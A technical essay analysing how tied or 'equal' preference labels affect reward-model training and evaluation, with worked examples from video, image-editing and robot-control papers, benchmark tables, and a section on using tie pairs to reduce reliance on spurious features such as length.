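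Some comparison interfaces let raters mark both responses as bad, but merging these votes with ordinary ties loses that information. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of about 1.8 million chatbot battles, counts both kinds of vote as half a win for each model. This does little harm to the ratings of whole models, which correlate at 0.999 with ratings from decisive votes alone. A reward model, however, has to score individual responses, so it needs to learn that two bad responses both belong below good ones. It can't learn this from the votes once the developer has given both kinds the same half label.

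### Isolated high scores

*SoliReward* argues that win-ties help by limiting how much scores vary among passing videos. Strict pairs require only that passing videos score above failing ones, so the reward model may give some passing videos far higher scores because of an irrelevant feature, perhaps a slow camera movement. During reinforcement learning, the generator then learns to produce more of that feature, which raises the reward without improving the videos.

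How much win-ties can help depends on how training uses the scores. Here, the generator makes eight videos for each prompt. Each video's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four videos fail with a score of −2, three pass with 2, and one passes with 8:

| Score of the outlier | Its advantage | Advantage of each other passing video |
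|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.19 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.87 |

If ties bring the outlier down from 8 to 3, training reinforces the other good videos more than twice as strongly.

This protection weakens as the generator improves. If all eight videos pass and seven have the same score, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65 whether it leads by 6 points or by 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever difference remains, so win-ties can't stop the generator from learning to produce a spurious feature that raises scores slightly but consistently.

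The team's plots support part of the argument, showing that with win-ties, the scores of passing videos were more concentrated at the high end and the top-ranked videos in each group had smaller advantages. But the team doesn't show that the isolated high scores belonged to videos with a shared flaw. The generator trained with strict pairs alone also improved on both automatic measures, so there is no sign that exploitation made it worse than the original generator. Having people examine the highest-scoring videos from each reward model would test the explanation more directly.

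Another of the team's experiments suggests that giving good videos equal scores isn't enough. The team added a classification loss, which pushes the scores of passing videos toward one end of the scale and those of failing videos toward the other. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, but fidelity fell from 0.900 to 0.883 and motion quality from 0.330 to 0.115. The team attributes this to the average gap between passing and failing videos, which shrank from 3.72 to 2.97. But shrinking every gap by the same factor wouldn't matter, because the advantage calculation removes the scale of the scores. The result could also be explained by the loss of score differences among failing videos, which would fit the case against lose-ties.

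### Ties that hide offsetting strengths

A tie can also hide two clear preferences. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for image editing, where a user gives an image and an instruction such as "replace the apples with oranges". Annotators rated each edited image from 1 to 4, separately for instruction following and visual quality. If image A gets 4 and 2 while image B gets 2 and 4, their totals are equal, but A follows the instruction better and B looks better.

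Wu and colleagues enter such a pair twice, once with A as the winner and once with B. They expect the contradiction to teach the model about trade-offs between the two qualities. It can't do so directly if the reward model gives a single score, because neither copy records which quality its winner is better on. As with any tie entered in both orders, the two copies are equivalent to one pair with a label of 0.5 and double weight, so the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score.

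The EditReward model has a separate output for each quality, but its main version averages them before computing the ranking loss. Each tied pair therefore pushes an image's two outputs in the same direction by the same amount. If the outputs correctly put A ahead by 2 on instruction following and B ahead by 2 on visual quality, the average gap is zero, which satisfies the loss. Reversing those leads or giving both images identical scores would satisfy it equally well.

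The model can also fit opposite labels for a tied pair by raising the uncertainty it predicts for each score, without closing the gap between the scores. Under a logistic model of preferences, a gap of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73 when both scores are certain, but about 0.61 when their variances add up to 10. Training on opposite labels favours the higher uncertainty, so the pair's average scores may stay apart.

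A developer could make better use of these pairs by using the separate ratings to train the instruction-following output with A as the winner and the visual-quality output with B as the winner. The two labels would no longer contradict each other, and the developer could choose how to weigh the qualities afterwards.

The reported experiment doesn't show whether duplication helps. Wu and colleagues compared a model trained on 130,000 pairs without it to a model trained on 200,000 pairs with it:

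| Benchmark | 130,000 pairs, no duplication | 200,000 pairs, with duplication |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 62.24 | 63.97 |
| AURORA-Bench | 51.36 | 53.33 |
| ImagenHub | 32.45 | 36.18 |
| EditReward-Bench | 37.81 | 36.78 |

The extra data alone could explain the three gains. The drop was on the paper's own benchmark, which favours edits with small differences in quality. Better handling of ties should help most on such edits. The scores are consistent with a test of 484 items. If the test was that size, the drop is five items and could easily be chance.

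They also report a smoother training loss with duplication. This could happen even if the model didn't improve, because when two images' scores are close, each copy of the pair has a loss near 0.69 whichever image is labelled as preferred.

A half label can still be reasonable for a pair whose responses have offsetting strengths when one score has to apply to all users. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree because of different perspectives rather than mistakes. It recommends that reward models treat such pairs as ties or give the preferred response only a small lead, since a language model trained on a large lead would learn to favour one perspective. The half label limits that lead, but the reward model has to learn about the trade-off from other data.

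### When leaving out "equal" labels helped

Results from robot control show that tie labels can be worse than no labels. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, asked Google's Gemini to compare pairs of short robot recordings. Gemini saw three frames from each and could name a winner or call them equal. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each of four simulated tasks, then trained with and without the "equal" labels, using four random seeds:

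| Task | Share of "equal" labels | Success with them | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3.03% | 80.0 ± 2.8% | 82.1 ± 4.5% |
| Sweep Into | 11.41% | 62.0 ± 4.5% | 65.5 ± 7.1% |
| Plate Slide | 35.53% | 51.1 ± 3.3% | 56.3 ± 4.9% |
| Door Open | 10.32% | 69.5 ± 7.7% | 70.9 ± 6.7% |

Success was higher without the ties on every task, and the largest gain came on the task with the most ties. The average gain is 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the ranges are standard deviations, so the evidence is only suggestive. Some of the gain is probably noise, given that success on Drawer Open rose by 2.1 points with only 3% of the labels removed.

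Gemini may often have labelled pairs "equal" because three frames didn't show enough to choose a winner. When it picked a winner, it was right about 81% of the time on Plate Slide and about 70% on the other tasks. Plate Slide's higher accuracy could be because Gemini labelled many of the hard pairs there "equal", but one task isn't enough to establish the pattern.

These results don't transfer directly to reward modelling, because Luu and colleagues didn't train a reward model. Their method trains the robot's controller to assign higher probability to the actions in the preferred recording. The formula multiplies the losing recording's log-probability by a parameter λ. If λ is below 1, an "equal" label on two equally probable recordings raises the probability of both. When both recordings show failures, the controller learns to imitate both. In a reward model, half labels would only bring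 the two scores closer together.

Even correctly labelled ties may add nothing to training. Some of the tied pairs in *RENEW* may have contained two identical predictions, which any model would score equally, so they would have produced no gradient.

### Keeping, relabelling or dropping a tie

A developer who knows why a pair was labelled "same" can choose a treatment to match:

| Reason for the label | Treatment |
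|---|---|
| Both items meet a standard that leaves little room for improvement | Keep the tie |
| An annotator compared the items and saw no difference | Keep it, with a half label or a tolerance band |
| Both items failed when annotators judged them separately | Drop the tie, and pair each failure with a success |
| Strengths offset each other, and each quality has its own rating and output | Relabel it as one strict pair for each quality |
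| Strengths offset each other, and the model has a single score | Use one half label, or the share of votes if several people judged the pair |
| The annotator couldn't judge the pair | Drop it |

Most existing datasets don't record the reason for a tie, but the same forced-choice test on a sample can help recover it. If two new annotators independently pick a winner for each of 200 tied pairs, random choices would give 50% agreement, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Agreement on 60% of the pairs would be good evidence that many of them have a preferred response, provided the developer shuffles the order for each annotator so that a shared habit of picking the second response can't produce the agreement. More votes on those pairs would then give a winner or a soft target. For new data, separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't judge" would record the reason.

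The reward model's scores can show which ties to check first. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that a tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both responses equally, so they select the ties with the widest score gaps. They construct their ties so that both responses are equally good, so a wide gap signals an error in the model. With human labels, the annotator may be wrong instead. A second annotator should therefore review the ties with the widest gaps before the developer trains on them, because these ties change the model most, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong.

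## Measuring reward models near the decision boundary

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on strict pairs, meaning how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Strict accuracy doesn't measure score gaps between tied responses, so a gain like Quark's doesn't mean that tied scores moved closer together. Measuring those gaps requires held-out ties or prompts with several equally good answers.

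### Equal accuracy, different gaps

Suppose we test two reward models, A and B, on 100 strict pairs and 50 ties. Both give the same score gaps on the strict pairs. The winner leads by 3 in 80 pairs and by 0.5 in 10, and the loser leads by 1 in the other 10, so both models have a strict accuracy of 90%. On the ties, A gives gaps of ±0.2 and B gives gaps of ±5. A language model trained on B's scores could gain more reward by switching between two equally good answers than by replacing a bad answer with a good one.

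The simplest check is the distribution of |Δ| on held-out ties, but it must be compared with the distribution on strict pairs. Dividing all of B's scores by 100 cuts its gaps on ties to 0.05, yet they are still wider than its gaps on strict pairs. Smaller gaps on ties show a better decision boundary only if the gaps on strict pairs shrink less. Chen and colleagues' DPO experiments meet this standard because the Rao–Kupper loss narrowed the gaps on ties far more than those on clear pairs. SoliReward's plots show only that the gaps between passing videos became smaller.

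Three-way accuracy asks the model to predict a win, a loss or a tie. It predicts a tie whenever |Δ| < ε, where ε is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. The results depend heavily on that choice:

| ε | Model A | Model B | Model A with every score multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 86.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| 3.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 93.3% |
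| 6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 86.7% |

At ε = 0.3, A looks far better than B, but multiplying A's scores by 10 eliminates its advantage without changing any rankings. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate ε for each model, fitted on validation pairs. For a three-outcome model, ε can also be computed from the model's own tie parameter. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie is the most probable outcome when |Δ| is below log((θ² − 2)/θ), which is 1.53 for θ = 5.

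Calibration is another check. If a model predicts a 55% chance that the first response wins, people should prefer that response about 55% of the time. Checking only the predictions near one half would miss B's problem, because B's gap of 5 on a tied pair corresponds to a prediction of 99.3%. The evaluator should also take pairs on which people are evenly split and check the model's predictions for them. Rescaling B's scores wouldn't fix the problem. Dividing them by 10 lowers the prediction on a tied pair to 62%, but also lowers it on a typical strict pair from 95% to 57%.

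### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

A prompt with several correct answers allows a test that needs no ε. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, compares the spread among correct answers with their distance from wrong ones. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, describe its construction. Each prompt comes with one or more correct responses and at least three wrong ones, and the model has to pass two tests:

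$$\text{accuracy: } c_{\min} > w_{\max}, \qquad \text{margin: } c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$$

Here *c*<sub>min</sub> and *c*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest scores among the correct responses, and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score among the wrong ones. The final score is 0.6 times the share of prompts that pass the accuracy test plus 0.4 times the share that pass the margin test.

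Suppose the correct answers score 4, 5 and 6 and the best wrong answer scores 3. The model passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because the lowest correct answer is only 1 point above the best wrong one, while the highest and lowest correct answers are 2 points apart. If the correct answers scored 5, 5.5 and 6, the model would pass both. Multiplying every score by 10 changes neither result.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran four widely used reward models on the subset:

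| Reward model | Accuracy | Margin | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0% | 52.0% | 80.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2% | 46.1% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 83.3% | 44.1% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 68.6% | 20.6% | 49.4 |

Skywork V1 scores every correct answer above every wrong one on nearly all prompts, but on almost half of them the correct answers' scores are at least as far from each other as from the best wrong answer's score. The percentages are consistent with a test of 102 prompts, so a margin result near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the two Skywork models' margin results could easily be chance.

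The margin test is lenient when wrong answers score very low. Two correct answers can score 10 points apart, at 10 and 20, and still pass if the best wrong answer scores −5. Viswanathan and colleagues object that common reinforcement-learning methods reward a response for scoring above a baseline, such as its group's average. If a group contains only those two correct answers, training will favour the one that scored 20, no matter how low a wrong answer would have scored.

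### Specificity and discriminative ability

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures that look at every pair of answers instead of only the extremes. Discriminative ability is the share of better–worse pairs in which the better answer leads by more than ε. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores are within ε of each other:

$$D(\varepsilon) = P(r_a > r_b + \varepsilon \mid a \text{ better}), \qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P(|r_a - r_b| \le \varepsilon \mid a, b \text{ equal})$$

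One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has six correct answers in the test because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won a title. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, gets −18.8. At ε = 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

A larger ε raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. Juan Sebastián Cabal, another winner, scores −15.4, which is 3.4 above Sock and much further below Djokovic. Raising ε to 4 turns the lead over Sock into a false tie, but it also makes Cabal and Farah, who are 3.9 apart, count as equal. The same ε would be useless for ArmoRM because its scores on this prompt all lie between 0.03 and 0.09, so every pair would count as a tie.

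A simple model shows that perfect rankings don't prevent this problem. Suppose each step up in quality adds 1 to the score, and each response also gets a random error between −½ and ½. A better response then always scores higher, so strict accuracy is 100%. For neighbouring quality levels and ε between 0 and 1, Viswanathan and colleagues derive

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \tfrac12\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)$$

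At ε = 0, discriminative ability is 100% and specificity is 0%. At ε = 0.1, they are 99.5% and 19%. Their average peaks at 83.3% when ε = ⅔. Replacing the scores with whole-number levels could raise both measures to 100% if the cut-off between levels falls in the right place.

### Turning scores into clusters

The proposed method looks for these levels without retraining the reward model. It scores each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's internal values (Monte Carlo dropout), and uses the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. It then calculates the probability that two responses' underlying scores differ by less than a chosen width. Responses join the same cluster only if that probability is high enough for every pair in it. Each response's new score is its cluster's rank.

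Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to choose the width and the required probability for each reward model. For Skywork V1, the width is 10. If the dropout variation is small, that width would put Djokovic's −1.3 and Hsieh Su-wei's −8.2 in one cluster, which is right because both won titles. It would also leave Cabal and Farah in a lower cluster with Sock and the other wrong answer.

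To compare models with different scales, the researchers normalised the scores for each prompt and set ε to 10% of their spread. They chose this value because it gave the unclustered models their best results in most settings. The adjustment has a weakness, since one absurd answer with a very low score stretches the range and makes the other answers look more alike. These are the results on RewardBench 2 Ties, before and after clustering:

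| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | RewardBench 2's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

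Clustering raises the new average and lowers the benchmark's own score for all four models. The benchmark penalises clustering more because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer shares a cluster with a correct one. On GRM, the share of prompts that pass the accuracy test drops from 83.3% to 35.3%. Clustering makes the scores of equally good answers more equal, but it also makes the model somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new average weights these two abilities equally, so even a model that gave every answer the same score would get 50.

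Viswanathan and colleagues also report that clustering improved the margin result for three of the four models, but part of the improvement looks like an artefact. Under the definition above, a prompt can't pass on margin without passing on accuracy, because the spread among correct answers is never negative. But clustered GRM passes the margin test on 59.8% of prompts, far more than it passes on accuracy. The code probably counts a prompt as passing when all its correct answers share a cluster with the best wrong answer, which makes both sides of the comparison zero.

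The size of the gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. In an appendix, the clustered model averages 70.9 with the same default of four dropout samples, compared with 70.8 without clustering.

The reinforcement-learning results are a more practical test. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward model, with and without clustering, at two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Over three benchmarks, this gives 24 comparisons with three seeds each. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10, and the researchers count no significant losses in the other 14. These counts don't show how large some of the changes were. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with clustering because one run failed. With ArmoRM, it rose from 20.8% to 45.1%.

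The policies seem to benefit from training on coarser scores, but this doesn't mean the reward models' boundaries improved. Clustering leaves the underlying scores unchanged, whereas a tie loss would have to change them.

### Two and three outcomes in video reward models

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* directly compares training with and without ties. Annotators judged 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well each video matched its prompt. The researchers trained a two-outcome model and a three-outcome model under otherwise identical settings. The final reward model, VideoReward, uses the three-outcome loss.

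They tested both on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has 26,457 labelled pairs. For accuracy with ties, they tried every possible ε for each model and kept the one with the highest result, following a 2023 method by Deutsch, Foster and Freitag. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose ε on the test data. However, models with different score scales can be compared fairly, since shrinking all of a model's scores by the same factor would leave its best result unchanged.

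The share of ties in the table is an estimate based on a random scorer's results. A random scorer does best either by never predicting a tie, which gets half of the strict pairs right, or by always predicting one.

| Label | Estimated share of ties | Strict accuracy, two → three outcomes | Accuracy with ties, two → three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47% | 77.1 → 76.3 | 52.3 → 60.5 |
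| Motion quality | 59% | 73.5 → 72.4 | 59.4 → 64.6 |
| Match with the prompt | 26% | 71.6 → 72.1 | 53.1 → 53.6 |
| Overall quality | 17% | 72.6 → 73.4 | 61.2 → 61.5 |

The gains on visual and motion quality are good evidence of a better decision boundary. Three-way accuracy rose by 8.2 and 5.2 points while strict accuracy fell by about 1 point, so the three-outcome model didn't gain by ranking strict pairs better. On motion quality, the two-outcome model scored barely above the 59.0% it would get by calling every pair a tie, so its score gaps contained almost no usable information about which pairs were ties.

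The last two rows provide little information about ties. If the two-outcome model never predicted a tie on overall quality, it would get 72.6% of the strict pairs right, or about 60.4% of all pairs. Choosing the best ε raised accuracy on all pairs by less than a percentage point. When ties are this rare, predicting them makes the model miss nearly as many strict pairs it would have gotten right as it correctly identifies ties.

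GenAI-Bench, a different benchmark whose videos come mostly from older generators, showed no clear change either. Accuracy with ties rose from 47.7% to 48.3% on 1,891 pairs, a difference well within chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the three-outcome loss from that of the extra data. A two-outcome model trained on the same ties with labels of one half might have made the same gains.

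*Reward Lightning* reports much higher results with the same kind of loss. On overall quality in VideoGen-RewardBench, its reward model reaches 72.2% with ties, compared with 61.3% for VideoReward. Its strict accuracy is also higher, at 86.6% compared with 73.6%. Because 17% of the pairs are ties, a model with that strict accuracy would score about 72.1% without predicting any ties, so the 11-point lead comes almost entirely from ranking strict pairs better.

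Results on GenAI-Bench give some evidence that Reward Lightning's model also handles ties better. About a third of the benchmark's pairs are ties. The model would score about 53% if it never predicted a tie, but its reported score is 59.9%. The same calculation for VideoReward gives 49.2%, almost exactly its reported 49.4%.

This still doesn't show that the tie loss was responsible. The two reward models differ in size, training data and design. The main ablations in *Reward Lightning* vary the data, the scoring layer and a form of margin clipping, but not the number of outcomes in the loss. The clipping stops training from widening the score gap on an easy pair, such as a real video against a generated one, once that gap exceeds the average on harder pairs. Without clipping, accuracy with ties falls from 72.2% to 62.2%, a drop nearly as large as the lead over VideoReward. The printed objective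 with clipping doesn't contain a tie term, although the text mentions the three-outcome loss.

The training ties were also computed from ratings, not declared by annotators. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on prompt match, motion and visual quality. The team gave the first two twice the weight of the third, added up the ratings, and labelled a pair as a tie if the totals differed by at most 1. As in EditReward, some tied pairs will therefore have different strengths that cancel out in the totals.

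### When the model itself declares a tie

Some reward models produce so few distinct scores that they often give both items in a pair the same score. The evaluator must decide how to count these ties, and that decision can change the order of a leaderboard.

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video reward models on 8,000 pairs that each have a known winner. Most of the losing videos are good videos with one property damaged, for example by cutting the video into six segments and shuffling them. The rest came from a weaker generator. People picked the intended winner in 96.4% of the pairs they checked, so a model that calls such a pair a tie has usually missed a visible difference.

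Li and colleagues count ties as wrong in their main results and leave them out in an appendix. The last column adds a rule that gives half a point for each tie, calculated from their figures:

| Reward model | Share of pairs tied | Ties count as wrong | Ties left out | Half a point per tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.6% (1st) | about 73% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% (5th) | about 70% (joint 2nd) |
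| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 71.3% (2nd) | about 68.5% (6th) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.7% (9th) | about 50% (9th) |

VisionReward moves from seventh to second when ties are excluded from the denominator, although its scores stay the same. It answers 64 yes-or-no questions about each video and adds up the weighted answers, so two similar videos can easily get the same total. PickScore falls from second to fifth because it almost never ties and so gains nothing from the exclusion.

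Leaving ties out favours a model that ties on difficult pairs. On shuffled videos, VisionReward's accuracy is 27.7% with ties counted as wrong and 47.4% without them, so it tied on about 42% of the pairs. On videos from one of the weaker generators, it tied on only about 3%. Counting ties as wrong instead rewards guessing, because a model that picks a winner at random when it can't distinguish two videos would score higher than one that reports a tie. Giving half a point for each tie removes that incentive, since a random guess also earns half a point on average.

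None of these rules can test whether a model correctly predicts ties, because every pair in the benchmark has a winner. Li and colleagues showed their human raters 64 pairs of identical clips, and the raters called all of them ties. These pairs would be too easy for most reward models, which give identical inputs identical scores. A useful test would add pairs of different videos that people judge equally good, and count a predicted tie as correct on those pairs and wrong on the rest.

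## Tie pairs as a guard against spurious features

When a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, it is responding to something other than quality, such as length or tone. Strict pairs can teach it to do this. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, rewarding length helps the model predict the winner. A tie between a long and a short answer has the opposite effect. If the two differ only in length, training can close the gap between their scores only by giving length less weight. The reward model should then do better on new data where longer answers are not usually better.

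### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model computes an answer's score as *a* times its quality plus *b* times its length. The score gap for a pair is then

$$\Delta = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell$$

where Δq and Δℓ are the differences in quality and length. Length has no value in itself, so *b* should be zero.

Suppose every strict label is correct. The winner is better by 1 unit of quality in half of the pairs and by 3 units in the other half. In both halves, the winner is also 1 unit longer in 80% of pairs and 1 unit shorter in the rest.

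For small gaps, the strict loss −log σ(Δ) is close to log 2 − Δ/2 + Δ²/8, which is lowest at Δ = 2. The half-label loss has no −Δ/2 term, so it is lowest at Δ = 0. With these approximations, training is a least-squares fit with a target of 2 for strict gaps and 0 for tied gaps. Quality alone can't produce a gap of 2 on every strict pair, because the winner's quality lead is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3. Length improves the fit by adding a similar amount to most gaps.

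The table shows the fitted weights. The tied answers are equally good and differ only in length. The last column shows the result for a test pair in which one answer is 1 unit better but 3 units shorter than the other.

| Training pairs | Quality weight *a* | Length weight *b* | Lead of the better, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 0.72 | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| 10% ties, 1 unit apart in length | 0.73 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
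| 25% ties, 1 unit apart | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 50% ties, 1 unit apart | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 10% ties, 3 units apart | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Without tie pairs, the model ranks the worse answer first because it is longer. Tie pairs whose answers differ in length by 3 units reduce this bias as much at 10% of the data as pairs that differ by 1 unit do at 50%. This is because the tie loss grows with the square of the difference.

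The numbers are only illustrative, since a gap of 2 isn't small. With the exact loss and error-free labels, the quality weight would keep growing while the length weight levelled off near 0.69, so quality would eventually dominate, but only after very long training.

### Mean bias and correlation

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) solves the general version of this problem. It analyses DPO for log-linear policies, in which training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features. The same mathematics applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. The paper uses the same small-gap approximation and divides the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones.

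With one feature of each kind and β = 1, their solution for the length weight reduces to

$$b = \frac{2\,(C_{qq}\,\mu_\ell - C_{q\ell}\,\mu_q)}{C_{qq}\,C_{\ell\ell} - C_{q\ell}^2}$$

Here μ is the winner's average lead in quality or length, and each *C* is the average product of two leads.

Length can enter through two channels. One is mean bias, when winners are longer on average (μ_ℓ is not zero), which raises the length weight from the first training step. The other is what Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, when *C*_qℓ is not zero. Despite the name, a positive *C*_qℓ lowers the length weight in this formula. If winners are not longer than losers on average, but are longer when their quality lead is large, the fitted length weight is negative, because a negative weight brings the large gaps down toward 2. In the example, leakage (1.2 × 2 = 2.4) partly cancels mean bias (5 ×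 0.6 = 3.0).

Their main theorem is that if either channel is active, the spurious weights are almost always non-zero, even with unlimited data. More pairs from the same source make the estimates of these averages more precise but don't change the averages. If the relationship between length and quality changes after training, the resulting error remains no matter how large the dataset was.

The theorem does not apply when the two channels cancel exactly. The paper treats this as a coincidence, but it happens in the standard textbook case where the feature differences are jointly normal and the labels depend only on quality. Then μ_ℓ/μ_q equals *C*_qℓ/*C*_qq and the length weight is zero. Given enough data, the exact Bradley–Terry loss also gives length no weight if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model can measure quality as they do. In one of the paper's simulations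 with this design, the spurious weights overshot early in training and then drifted down. This is consistent with a long-run value of zero, although the weights were still above the predicted level when training ended.

The reward model will therefore keep relying on length only if something departs from this ideal. Annotators may favour longer answers, or the reward model may measure quality imperfectly, so that length helps it predict the winner. Both are likely in real preference data, but the theorem alone doesn't show how large the effect will be.

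### What balanced labels guarantee

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. They pick the winner of each pair at random, which on average has the same effect as a label of one half, and they leave the DPO loss unchanged. Always picking the longer response as the winner would add mean bias instead of reducing it.

They prove that this reduces reliance on spurious features when gaps are small and tied responses match exactly in their causal features. In the simplest case, the spurious features vary equally and independently of one another, with an average squared difference of λ₀ in strict pairs and σ² in ties. If strict pairs make up a share α of the data, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

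$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

When σ² is five times λ₀, the weights shrink to at most 64% of their former size if 10% of the training pairs are ties, and to at most 17% if half are. The weights in linear simulations with the same ratio of σ² to λ₀ matched the formula.

The proof also requires a stability condition, which excludes sets of ties that strengthen the strict data's overall pull toward spurious features. The condition always holds with one causal and one spurious feature, but it can fail with several spurious features. Even when it holds, the theorem limits only the combined effect of the spurious features, so their individual weights can still grow.

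Suppose that winners in the earlier example also have one unit more formatting in 80% of pairs, independently of their lead in quality, and that the longer response has more formatting in 90% of pairs. With strict pairs alone, length and formatting each get a weight of 0.20. Adding an equal number of ties that differ only in length, by one unit, reduces the length weight to 0.05 but raises the formatting weight to 0.30. If the ties instead vary independently in both features, both weights fall to 0.11. A developer who removes one known bias should therefore check whether a related one has grown.

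### When tied answers differ in quality

Moya and colleagues point out that exact ties can remove some of the distortion caused by the correlation with spurious features, rather than weaken the causal features. In the two-feature example, the quality weight rose from 0.72 to 0.77.

The result changes if the tied answers aren't equally good. The next table returns to that example, with as many ties as strict pairs and tied answers one unit apart in length:

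| Quality difference within tied pairs | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| No ties in training | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 unit, unrelated to length | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 units, shorter answer always better | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 unit, shorter answer always better | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Random errors in the tie labels lower the quality weight, because the model learns to ignore real differences. The last two rows describe a judge who favors length and so calls a short answer equal to a longer, slightly worse one. These ties still reduce the length weight when the difference in quality is small, but they increase it once the difference reaches about half a unit. To give both answers the same reward, the model has to treat extra length as making up for lower quality.

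Tie training therefore depends on the judge's errors being small compared with the spurious differences in the pairs. Near-ties are good enough, so suitable pairs are easier to find. But a biased judge can make the reward model rely more on spurious features.

Judging ties more carefully than ordinary pairs can partly address the bias problem. Suppose annotators usually check answers quickly and tend to prefer the ones that sound confident. The developer can have experts spend longer on a smaller set to find answers of equal quality, then train the reward model on those ties. This reduces the weight the model gives to sounding confident, as long as the tied answers differ in how confident they sound. But it can't remove a bias that the experts share, which would also affect their strict labels.

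### Experiments with reversed correlations

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network by passing known causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function, so the network never saw them separately. They then reversed the correlation between the two kinds of feature in the test data. A network trained on strict pairs alone ranked about 25% of the test pairs correctly, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70% with about 32,000 pairs. Ties helped little when the training set was small.

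They also compared accuracy on pairs where the spurious features favoured the better item with accuracy on pairs where those features favoured the worse one. Tie training reduced the difference from about 70 percentage points to 45. The 45-point difference and the 70% accuracy on the harder pairs must come from different test sets or training sizes, because together they would imply 115% accuracy on the easier pairs.

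For a language-model test, they used DPO to train Llama 3.2 1B to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the features that determined a hotel's value. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details had no effect on value, but they followed it almost perfectly in training. The ties, with random labels, paired hotels of nearly equal value. The table gives accuracy when the correlation was kept, removed or reversed:

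| Training | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in those details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The tie-trained models had more training data because the ties were added to the full strict set. But the amount of data can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie, since both runs used the same number of ties. Ties with large spurious differences were more useful, as the theory predicts.

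The best model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which can happen when a model still gives the spurious details some weight. If the details follow value almost perfectly in reverse, they reduce the better hotel's lead by a similar share in every pair and rarely overturn it, whereas random details can easily outweigh a small lead. An accuracy of 87% on reversed data therefore doesn't mean that the model had stopped using the spurious details.

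The researchers built these tests so that they knew which features were spurious. They leave natural preference data, where nobody can separate the features so cleanly, to later work.

### Choosing ties by their score gap

*Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 paper by a partly overlapping team, tests whether the ties with the widest score gaps can replace a much larger set of ties. Moya and colleagues measure the gaps with a model trained only on strict pairs, then train a new model on the strict pairs and the selected ties.

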